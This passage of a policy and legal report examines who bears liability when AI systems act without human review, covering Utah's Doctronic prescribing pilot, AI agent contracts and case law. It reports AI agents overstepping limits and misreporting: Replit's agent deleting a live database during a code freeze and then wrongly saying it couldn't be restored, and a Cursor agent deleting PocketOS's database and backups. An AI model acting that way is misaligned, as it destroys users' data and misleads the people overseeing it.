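Doctronic says on its page for the Utah service that its treatment plans matched those of board-certified doctors 99.2% of the time. The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, not prescription renewals. Company scientists wrote the study, and Perrone reported in July that nobody independent had reviewed it.

Urgent care mostly involves new, short-lived complaints, whereas the hard part of renewing a prescription is noticing that the medicine no longer suits the patient, perhaps because their kidneys have got worse. In the same study, the software's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases. The treatment plans presumably matched more often because different minor illnesses often get the same treatment. Neither figure measures what happened to the patients afterwards.

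Utah has published results for actual renewals from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations to renew and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the others, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors thought 31% of its referrals were overcautious.

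Out of 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72, and the first doctor wanted more information on six or seven of those. Without advance review, those six or seven would have gone straight to the pharmacy. A second doctor usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors approved. In about two of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewal and neither doctor approved.

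The 97% figure favors the software because it counts a case as agreement if either doctor says yes. For its newer pilots, in which AI makes the initial treatment decision, Utah requires at least 95% agreement before doctors stop reviewing those decisions in advance. Doctronic would meet that threshold at 97% but not at 91%.

The reviewing doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Utah has begun an independent evaluation and says in *Healthcare AI* that doctors agree with the software about as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible comparison, because doctors don't always agree with each other. But the American College of Physicians warns that agreement rates alone don't establish that the software is safe to use independently. Doctors who see only what the software collected can agree with it and still miss something it never asked about.

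About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the disagreements between the software and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A doctor was checking every renewal, so these findings can't show how many incidents there would be without one.

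### Who answers for a bad renewal

Utah suspended some licensing rules for Doctronic, but the agreement doesn't "waive or modify any legal remedies" available to anyone the technology harms. It makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and requires it to indemnify the AI office and the state's licensing division. It doesn't require Doctronic to indemnify patients, who have to prove a claim in the ordinary way.

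Doctronic then tried to use its terms to take away much of what the agreement had preserved. In the terms the office reviewed in May 2026, the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A company can therefore advertise malpractice insurance while telling the same customers in the small print that they can't claim for malpractice. Doctronic's terms contradicted AMA policy, under which developers should accept liability in their agreements with users.

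The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. An undated state presentation lists updated terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements. According to the FAQ, companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. American courts often refuse to enforce such waivers in medical care, but a patient who reads that liability is capped at $200 may never call a lawyer.

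Without insurance, a young company might be unable to pay a large claim. But a malpractice policy normally pays only what the company legally owes, up to a limit and subject to exclusions, so it doesn't make a claim any easier to prove. The agreement signed in 2025 has no insurance clause. According to the FAQ, the state now requires companies in these pilots to insure against AI-related malpractice or to self-insure. A company that self-insures pays claims from its own money, so patients depend on it having enough. Insurers are still working out similar cover for general business agents.

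A patient who has started taking ibuprofen for a bad knee might renew a blood thinner through a chatbot that doesn't ask about painkillers, then have a serious bleed that costs $300,000. If this happened in phase 1, a doctor approved the renewal, so the patient could bring an ordinary malpractice claim against that doctor and probably the company. The doctor might answer that nothing in the file mentioned ibuprofen.

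In phase 3, a doctor's name is on the prescription, but probably no doctor saw the request. The state calls the named doctor an accountable practitioner. Under the agreement, though, the licensing division won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of renewals the software handles, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The patient could still sue, and the doctor would reply that they had never heard of the patient. The role could become a moral crumple zone if courts blame the doctor, or an empty formality if they don't.

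That leaves Doctronic, and courts haven't settled whether to judge prescribing software like a doctor or like a product. They would ask either whether a competent doctor would have renewed the prescription or whether the software was defective. The doctor's standard would probably suit this patient better, because any physician could testify that doctors ask about painkillers before renewing a blood thinner. Proving a software defect could require the kind of experts that Benavides's family needed. Under either standard, the office's proposal that the software ask about painkillers would help the patient if Doctronic had ignored it.

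### Objections and replies

Utah's launch announcement quoted a state senator's principle of "doctor, not device" (the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). But the AMA objected that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", since they give a doctor the chance to notice that something has changed. Eleven of the Utah Medical Licensing Board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

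State officials refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every decision. This is a good argument for phase 1, but it doesn't address the later phases, which were the board's concern. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, raised the same concern, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

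Utah's comparison with ordinary practice is a better argument. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a doctor's permission. Running out of medicine also harms patients. The office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, though Pavelle attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. The office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while a chatbot can do neither.

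Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, told TechTarget that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. Utah replies in its FAQ that the pilots provide no liability shield, that patients keep every remedy and that a named physician stands behind each prescription. All of this can be true without answering Mello, because keeping every remedy doesn't help patients much if nobody knows which one applies. The bans on broad disclaimers and uninsured pilots are more useful, and the state appears to have added both after the criticism began. Utah also lists Mello among its advisers.

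Doctronic's public replies have mostly been about access and safety. Its other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Perrone that the goal is to meet patients where they need care and that "we try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side". The company says it carries insurance, but unlike Digital Diagnostics, it doesn't appear to have promised to accept liability for its software's errors.

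Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Oskowitz has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes. If Doctronic tunes the software after phase 1, the 250 checks in each group will apply to a version that patients no longer use. Doctors would have to repeat at least some of the checks for the results to be useful.

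Utah has already gone beyond renewals with a pilot, begun in September 2026, in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams to new patients. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients before the software issues them. For the next 500 patients, doctors review the prescriptions daily after the software issues them, and after that they check a weekly sample.

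Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told the publication that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed FDA permission. The same question applies to Doctronic. Its executives wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had sought permission, and they consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. The FDA required a clinical trial before anyone could sell the eye test, and it said in July that it hadn't authorised any AI chatbots. If a court decided that Doctronic needed permission, Utah's agreement would be no defence, and an injured patient's lawyer could use the missing approval as evidence of carelessness.

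## AI agents sold as needing no human review: advertisements and contracts

A state regulator could object when Doctronic's terms withdrew what its publicity seemed to offer, but businesses that buy AI agents for office work usually have only their contract to rely on. In 2026 several sellers advertise agents that finish a job with nobody checking, while their contracts tell customers to check the work or exclude liability for most of what a customer could lose. A few offer guarantees of up to $10 million, which pay out if the agent does too little useful work but don't cover damage it causes.

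### What sellers advertise and what customers sign

No scale like SAE's has become standard for agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes one based on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Like SAE's scale, it treats the level as the maker's design choice, separate from the system's capability. Most of the agents described below leave the customer as an observer, or as an approver if the customer insists.

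Fin answers a company's customers and can cancel their orders, change their accounts and issue refunds. Its maker, until recently called Intercom, became part of Salesforce in September (Salesforce 2026). Fin's *The AI Agent built for enterprise scale* promises that the software will resolve issues "without human agent involvement" or hand them over at the right time. But Intercom's *Additional Product Terms* forbid businesses that use Fin to rely on any output "without independently evaluating its accuracy", including by human review. Fin issues refunds instantly, so nobody can review them first. A shop that uses Fin as advertised therefore seems to break its contract repeatedly, and under Intercom's *Terms & Policies* a violation can lead to account suspension.

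On a more generous reading, a shop that used Fin's simulated conversations before launch and later checked a sample of real ones could say it had evaluated the output. But the clause covers "any Output", so the seller would have the stronger argument after an expensive mistake. The *Product Specific Terms* of Helpshift, another customer-service company, contain almost the same sentence, so it may be standard wording that lawyers copy rather than a judgment about Fin's reliability.

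The gap isn't confined to review. Fin advertises 99.97% uptime, but under the same product terms no service level agreement applies to AI products.

Some sellers promise that their agents can work unsupervised in riskier settings. Fini, which sells to banks, insurers and others, advertises an agent that handles refunds, payment disputes and updates to identity checks "without a human in the loop". Fini also warns that a wrong answer in these industries is "a liability", but does not say who would be liable.

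Artisan's sales agent, Ava, finds prospective customers, writes to them and books meetings. In *Ava 2.0*, a launch post on Product Hunt, the company's chief executive calls it "fully autonomous" and says it runs a customer's sales outreach "on autopilot". The announcement for large companies, *Artisan launches Ava 2.0, the autonomous AI BDR built for enterprise* (Carmichael-Jack, 2026), is more careful and offers "approval gates wherever you want them". Under Artisan's *Terms of Use*, customers promise that their use will comply with the laws on sales calls and email and with the EU's AI Act. That promise covers messages Ava sends on autopilot, even if nobody has read them. Artisan retired its best-known slogan, "Stop hiring humans", in August 2026 and is hiring its first human sales development representative.

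Pilot, a bookkeeping company, makes the plainest claim. In February, Pilot (2026) announced an "AI Accountant" that runs the entire bookkeeping process "with zero human intervention". On the page *You're here to build a business, not categorize transactions*, Pilot asks whether customers still need to review transactions every month and answers "No." The software flags only "highly unusual items" for a person to review. An ordinary-looking mistake, such as putting the same supplier in the wrong category every month, could go unnoticed until the tax return. Pilot's *Client Services Agreement* (2026) requires individual arbitration unless the customer opts out, so most customers with the same error couldn't sue together.

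Pilot describes Meridian, its product for accounting firms, differently. Meridian produces "review-ready" accounts and works beneath a firm's existing team, according to Accounting Today's *Pilot touts Meridian, says AI comparable to seasoned accountant*. Pilot gives accounts for review to accountants, who can spot a bookkeeping error, but tells small-business owners, who often can't, that they don't need to look. By Abràmoff's reasoning about the eye test, Pilot should be liable for the errors those owners can't spot.

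Meridian at least assumes a reviewer in its description, and Cognition mostly does the same in marketing its coding agent, Devin. Devin can submit its work as a pull request, a proposed change that joins the product only when somebody accepts it, and Cognition's own measure of productivity excludes changes that nobody accepted. This fits Cognition's *Master Services Agreement* (2026), which leaves customers to decide where human review is appropriate. Cognition is a little less clear about review in *More Devins in More Places*, where it says that the Brazilian bank Itaú fixes 70% of its security vulnerabilities "automatically" with Devin.

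Cognition's earlier *Enterprise Terms of Service* instructed users to check factual statements independently. Its June 2026 agreement drops that instruction and disclaims all liability for a customer's "failure to review Output".

### How a liability cap works

A liability cap limits what a seller can owe a customer, however large the loss. Under Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025), the limit is the fees due in the twelve months before the claim.

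Suppose a furniture shop uses Fin to resolve 2,000 queries a month. Fin's price starts at $0.99 per outcome, according to the software review site G2. Counting only those charges, the cap is:

2,000 × $0.99 × 12 = $23,760

If the agent misreads the shop's returns policy and wrongly refunds 400 customers an average of $500 each, the shop loses $200,000. Even if it wins the largest possible award, it bears $176,240 of that itself. If it had signed up only two months before the refunds, the cap would be $3,960.

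The shop may not recover even the capped amount, because it still needs a valid claim. Intercom gives no warranty for the agent's output and excludes liability for the results of messages sent through its service. Its terms also exclude lost profits and lost data, whatever the amount.

Cognition's limits vary with the customer and the type of claim:

| Claim against Cognition | Most it would owe |
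|---|---|
| Customer who signed up on the website | Six months' fees |
| Enterprise customer, ordinary claim | Twelve months' fees |
| Enterprise customer, breach of confidentiality or an indemnity | Twice twelve months' fees |
| Enterprise customer, gross negligence or fraud | No limit |

The six-month figure comes from Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service* (2025). Under both contracts, customers must back up their own data, and Cognition accepts no liability for its loss or destruction. If Devin deleted an enterprise customer's database, the customer would probably have to prove gross negligence to recover much, and a single bad command from a widely used product may not be enough to prove it.

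The exceptions to Intercom's liability cap mostly protect Intercom. The customer's liability is unlimited if it breaks the restrictions on use or supplies data it had no right to share. Intercom loses the cap's protection only for some breaches of confidentiality.

Liability caps are normal in business software, for good reasons. A company that charges the furniture shop about $2,000 a month can't sensibly insure the shop's revenue, and the shop knows better than the seller how much it could lose on refunds. The shop also couldn't have recovered $200,000 from an employee who made the same mistakes. But most owners would watch a new employee and probably notice the mistakes well before the 400th refund. A seller who persuades the owner to stop watching removes that protection, and the cap leaves the owner with the loss.

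A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher liability cap, since a signed order form overrides the standard terms in Cognition's enterprise contract. The contract also replaces all earlier "representations and warranties", including those in advertisements, so a buyer relying on a sales claim about supervision should get it written into the order form.

### Guarantees, indemnities and insurance

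Fin and Devin come with financial guarantees, which pay in narrow circumstances:

| Guarantee | When it pays | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fin money-back | A new customer is dissatisfied within 90 days, after at least 250 paid conversations | Fin's fees, up to $1 million |
| Fin performance | Fin resolves less than 65% of queries for a customer with over 250,000 conversations a month | $1 million |
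| Devin productivity | Devin's work is worth less than a large enterprise customer's usage | Usage credits, up to $10 million |

Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) sets out the conditions of the money-back offer. Intercom refunds only what the customer spent on Fin, so the furniture shop could get back its fees but not its $200,000.

At the list price, a customer just large enough to qualify for the performance guarantee would pay about $1.9 million a year if Fin resolved 65% of its queries, so the payout is roughly half a year's fees. The company says Fin's average resolution rate is 67%, only two points above the 65% target. But the guarantee rewards closing queries, and a shopper who has just received a refund they weren't owed is unlikely to ask for a human. The furniture shop's 400 mistakes would therefore probably count as resolutions toward the target.

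Charging per outcome has the same limitation. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive says "we now carry a lot of the risk", meaning that Intercom earns less if Fin performs badly. That risk is 99 cents for each query Fin fails to resolve, whereas the shop loses $500 when Fin resolves one wrongly.

Wu (2026) explains in *AI should earn its keep* how Cognition calculates the value of work done by Devin, its AI agent. Another AI agent reviews each completed session, decides whether the output was useful and estimates how long a human engineer would have taken. Cognition multiplies the useful hours by a standard rate and, near the end of the annual contract, compares the total with the dollar value of the customer's usage. If a customer used $1 million of Devin and got 8,000 useful hours at an assumed $100 an hour, the shortfall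 would be $200,000. In *The AI Productivity Guarantee*, Cognition promises to cover the shortfall with free usage, not cash.

Cognition tested the estimates against those of its customers' engineers, which makes them more credible, but its own software still does the measuring. The published method also makes no deduction for harm, so if a customer accepted a change that took its website down a week later, the hours would presumably still count in Devin's favour.

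Copyright indemnities look more like a liability transfer, because they cover lawsuits by outsiders. Intercom and Cognition both promise to defend customers against claims that their services infringe somebody's intellectual property. But both exclude claims arising from "Customer Data", and both count the agent's output as Customer Data. Cognition's promise therefore covers a claim that the Devin software copies a rival's product, but apparently not a claim that code Devin wrote for a customer was copied from someone else.

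Cognition's contract goes further and requires the customer to indemnify Cognition against claims that customer data infringes intellectual property. Read literally, this clause would require a customer to pay Cognition's costs in a dispute over code that Cognition's agent wrote. Cognition might not enforce it that way, but a customer's lawyer should ask for output to be excluded from the clause.

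Insurance could fill some of these gaps. Fin has a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that includes quarterly tests in which people try to make the agent misbehave. The organisation behind the standard also sells insurance for agents, but Fin's advertising offers customers only the certificate, which is not an insurance policy.

A customer's existing insurance may not cover the loss either. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from the insurance data company Verisk. These policies mainly cover injury, damage to physical property and wrongs such as defamation, so the exclusions matter more when a chatbot defames someone than when an agent deletes a database, a loss the policies generally didn't cover anyway.

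### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying out the agent over 12 days. Lemkin had called a "code freeze", telling the agent to make no more changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored, and Lemkin recovered it manually, according to Fortune (2025).

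Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", said it "should never be possible", and didn't blame Lemkin for failing to supervise the agent. NDTV reports that Masad also promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Lemkin had relied on a written instruction to protect the data, and the new separation protects it even if the agent ignores the instruction. Lemkin lost time and had a bad scare, but the lasting harm seems to have been small.

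In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A single command to the company's hosting provider, Railway, deleted both the database and its backups. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

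In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, blames the agent, Railway's system and an industry that "markets AI safety faster than it ships it". Some of PocketOS's customers can't operate without its software, so they bore part of the loss too. According to PC Gamer, the story ended well thanks to Railway.

A supervisor who was only watching would not have had time to step in within nine seconds. Someone would have had to approve the command before it ran, and in the experiments on approval prompts, people often approved harmful actions when the prompt left out the consequences. A backup that the agent couldn't reach would have been more reliable than human approval.

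Both victims described their losses publicly and got help from companies with reputations to protect. A customer who can't attract public attention might get only what the contract provides, which could be nothing under terms like Cognition's.

### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

DoNotPay sold an online subscription as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of claiming the service could replace a human lawyer without testing whether its documents and advice were as good as a lawyer's. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay hadn't hired lawyers to check the service's quality. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer'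 website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

The FTC's order lets DoNotPay compare its service to a real lawyer if it has sufficient evidence, so it focuses on whether the seller has tested the product. California's regulator objected to Tesla's feature names because of what consumers would understand by them. The FTC's approach suits claims about AI agents well, because a good agent may be able to do a professional's work.

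In its complaint against Air AI, the FTC (2025) alleged that the company advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service representatives. The complaint also quotes a claim that the software had "infinite memory" and "perfect recall", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). But much of the case concerned allegations that Air AI told buyers they would make large earnings and then failed to honour its refund guarantees. The outcome was not a ruling on whether the company's agent could work unsupervised.

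Air AI settled with the FTC on 24 March 2026, according to MLex's *Air AI, owners settle with US FTC over allegedly deceptive practices* (2026). The proposed order contains a judgment of $18 million, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000, less than 0.3% of the total, because the company and its owners couldn't pay. The order also bans them from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any goods or services. The bans may protect future buyers, but $50,000 is little to divide among past buyers. A customer with an uncapped claim against a small AI agent company could likewise find that the company can't pay.

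The FTC brings few cases over deceptive AI marketing. DLA Piper (2026) counted three between April 2025 and February 2026, including one against Air AI.

The DoNotPay and Air AI cases left open whether a seller may tell customers to stop reviewing an agent's work. A claim of "zero human intervention" can be true even if the software gets the accounts wrong, but telling customers that they don't need to review the accounts implies that mistakes are rare or small enough to ignore. A seller can test that second claim, and under the standard in the DoNotPay order, a bookkeeping company would need evidence for it, such as a comparison of its software's error rate, including errors the software didn't flag, with that of human bookkeepers.

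## Who pays under current law when an unreviewed agent causes harm

A contract that limits an AI seller's liability binds only the customer who accepted it. If the agent harms someone else, they can sue under the general law, and will usually start with the deployer, the business using the agent. The deployer then has to recover what it can from the seller.

Suppose a camping shop with five employees pays €200 a month for an AI agent that reorders stock and answers customers' questions. The seller advertised the agent as needing no human review, so nobody at the shop reviews its work. The owner asks for 200 electric heaters. The agent instead orders 200 gas heaters, which cost €100 each and are safe only outdoors. It then tells a customer that she can use one in a closed caravan. She falls asleep with it running and gets carbon monoxide poisoning, which costs her €60,000 in lost earnings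 and care.

The supplier wants €20,000 for the heaters, the customer wants €60,000 for her injury, and the shop wants the seller to cover both.

### The supplier's bill

The supplier has the easiest claim, because it delivered what the order asked for. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every American state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law commission, has published a model law with a similar rule, which has force only in countries that adopt it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the model law makes the system's user responsible unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way.

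The exception wouldn't help the shop, because a camping shop might well want 200 gas heaters. If the agent had ordered 20,000, the supplier should have asked before shipping them. The seller's promise about review makes no difference, since the supplier had no part in it. The owner has to pay and try to resell the heaters. If they sell for €12,000, the shop has lost €8,000, as it would have if an employee had typed the wrong product code.

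### Why the customer sues the shop

The best-known decision on a chatbot's bad advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund.

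Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money. The tribunal accepted all of this. It understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also argued that the correct answer was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

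The decision doesn't bind any court, and Business Law Today points out that the tribunal isn't a court itself. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never produced, so a better-prepared company might do better. Still, the tribunal applied ordinary negligence law, and the caravan customer could make much the same argument. She asked a shop about a product it sells, and a wrong answer could obviously injure her. The heater is presumably labeled for outdoor use only, so a court might reduce her compensation for ignoring the label.

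The shop could argue that it took reasonable care by buying an agent whose seller said nobody needed to check it. Whether this defense succeeds depends on what the owner should have known about such agents.

### Acts that nobody expected

Reed and colleagues examine when users are responsible for things their AI did unexpectedly. They argue that responsibility normally assumes both knowledge and control, and that users have less of both when an agent chooses its own methods. When a human agent or a machine goes wrong, people's legal responsibility depends on which risks they could foresee and what precautions they took; it isn't absolute. The shop could therefore argue that it couldn't have predicted this particular answer.

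*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) rejects that kind of argument. It says that a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen, and that published cases of agents exceeding their instructions have made unpredictable behaviour itself a foreseeable risk. This seems right for the caravan, because most people who use chatbots know that they sometimes give wrong answers, and a wrong answer about a gas heater can kill. Reed and colleagues' doubts matter more for stranger events, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers to finish a task.

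Since 1 January 2026, California has barred one version of the defence. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The provision was a precaution, since the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in its bill analysis *AB 316* (2025), found no examples of defendants who had won with this argument.

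The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The California Chamber of Commerce and Technet, a technology industry group, had worried that the bill might exclude such evidence, but the final text explicitly allows it. In California, neither the shop nor the seller may argue that the agent acted by itself, but the shop may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The shop may also blame the seller for telling it not to check, and the seller may blame the shop for not checking.

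Regulated organisations find it harder to deny responsibility. Under European data protection law, whoever decides how personal data is processed must achieve certain results and be able to prove it. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated score that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for how it uses the output.

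British financial firms must also achieve outcomes set by their regulator, and some managers are personally responsible for them. In practice, though, regulators tend to be lenient with a firm that followed their guidance and had sensible controls. Reed and colleagues conclude that the real standard is closer to "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but short of a guarantee. A bank that stopped reviewing its agent because of an advertisement would struggle to meet it. In their view, even a policy of reviewing the agent's decisions isn't enough, because the bank must also put technical limits on what the agent can do.

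The paper also describes a perverse incentive. A firm that monitors its AI closely creates evidence that it knew about problems, while a firm that barely monitors it can plead ignorance. A seller's assurance that no monitoring is needed makes that plea more convincing. Microsoft funded the research, though the paper's main criticism, that regulators put too much of the risk on users and too little on suppliers, hardly serves Microsoft's interests.

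### Suing on the seller's promise

The shop could sue the seller for misrepresentation, using much the same argument that Moffatt used against Air Canada. The seller said the agent needed no review, which was wrong, and the shop lost money by relying on that statement. The seller would probably answer that "no review needed" is a slogan rather than a statement of fact, and that the shop had accepted terms that included an instruction to check the output.

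The reasoning in Moffatt helps the shop with the second point. If an airline can't rely on a correct page that contradicts its chatbot, a software company arguably shouldn't be able to rely on terms that contradict its advertisement. But Moffatt was a consumer, and courts expect businesses to read what they sign. Many contracts also replace everything the seller said beforehand. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable clause that excludes liability for misrepresentation, but the shop would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether a court would do so.

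A warranty is a promise about the product, and the shop can sue if it is broken without showing that the seller was careless. In American law, a factual claim in an advertisement can become a warranty if the product counts as goods. It is less clear whether this covers software rented by the month, and sellers commonly disclaim warranties for what an agent produces. Even if the shop won, a typical liability cap of twelve months' fees would limit its damages to €2,400.

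Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a user who accepts the terms takes on responsibility for safe use. The argument comes from a theory about how independent agents cooperate, not from law. The theory makes an exception for a tool that doesn't make its best effort to keep its "advertised promises", which would include a promise that nobody needs to review the work.

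### When the seller acts for its customer

A lawsuit over hiring software has opened another way to sue sellers. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and got none. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only sells software and that the discrimination laws don't cover it.

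In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims go ahead. The federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that a company can be such an agent if employers hand it a traditional part of their job, such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses people or software to do it.

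Lin wanted to avoid a gap in the law. At the hearing she described a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically black colleges, without telling the employers who use it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be.

Whether this theory applies can depend on how the seller describes its product. Lin distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision. She put Workday in the second group partly because the company offered on its website to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". A company that advertises software as deciding without human review therefore supplies evidence that its customers have delegated the decision.

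Lin ruled only on whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and no court has yet found that Workday discriminated. In May 2025 the court let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim, though Workday can later argue that their situations differ too much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In June 2026 Lin held that under California's discrimination law, Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable too, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

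The theory rests on the wording of discrimination laws, so it doesn't help the woman in the caravan. It may be easier for a rejected job applicant to sue an AI company than for someone its software nearly killed.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

In the EU, the caravan customer will have a better claim against the seller under a new directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Drive Pilot cars already on the road and agents already on sale by 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules. But the directive treats a substantial modification as a new product, even if it comes as a software update, so a seller that overhauls its agent in 2027 may bring the agent under the new rules.

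The maker's strict liability extends to software that customers use over the internet. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider how the maker presented it, so a seller that tells buyers not to check an agent's work raises the standard the agent has to meet. As in the Benavides case, this applies even if the customer never saw the advertisement, because the test concerns the public at large.

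Sellers can't use small print to bring the standard back down. According to the directive's recitals, which guide courts in interpreting it, warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe. Under the recitals, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

The customer still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the seller to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the seller refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the technology is so complex that she would still have excessive difficulty proving her case, the court presumes a defect, or its link to her injury, once she shows that it is likely. The seller can try to rebut these presumptions.

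The seller's contract with the shop doesn't protect the seller from her claim, because the directive forbids any contract term that limits what a maker owes an injured person. The €2,400 cap therefore doesn't apply, and the seller could owe her the full €60,000. The shop's failure to check the agent's answers doesn't reduce that sum, although the seller may be able to make the shop contribute afterwards. Her own carelessness can reduce the sum, so the label on the heater matters here too.

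The seller has one fairly good defence, which is that the agent's answer about the heater was just bad information. The directive excludes information, such as the content of e-books, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product after it printed health advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The customer would reply that a newspaper only prints what somebody wrote, whereas the agent generated the answer itself, and that under the directive's recitals software can cause damage "through its execution". Her argument seems better, but no court has decided the point.

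The shop can't recover its €8,000 under the directive. Only people can claim under it, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, any data used for professional purposes, and purely financial losses. PocketOS, the company whose database a coding agent deleted, would also have had no claim for its data. If the shop's liability insurer pays the customer, however, the insurer may be able to take over her claim and pursue the seller for the €60,000 without the cap.

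A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped the shop. Proposed by the European Commission in 2022, it would have made it easier for people and businesses to prove that somebody's carelessness with AI had caused their losses. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so the shop has to rely on its contract and national law.

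### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. It can still affect who pays, because under the EU's new product liability rules a court must presume a product is defective if it doesn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

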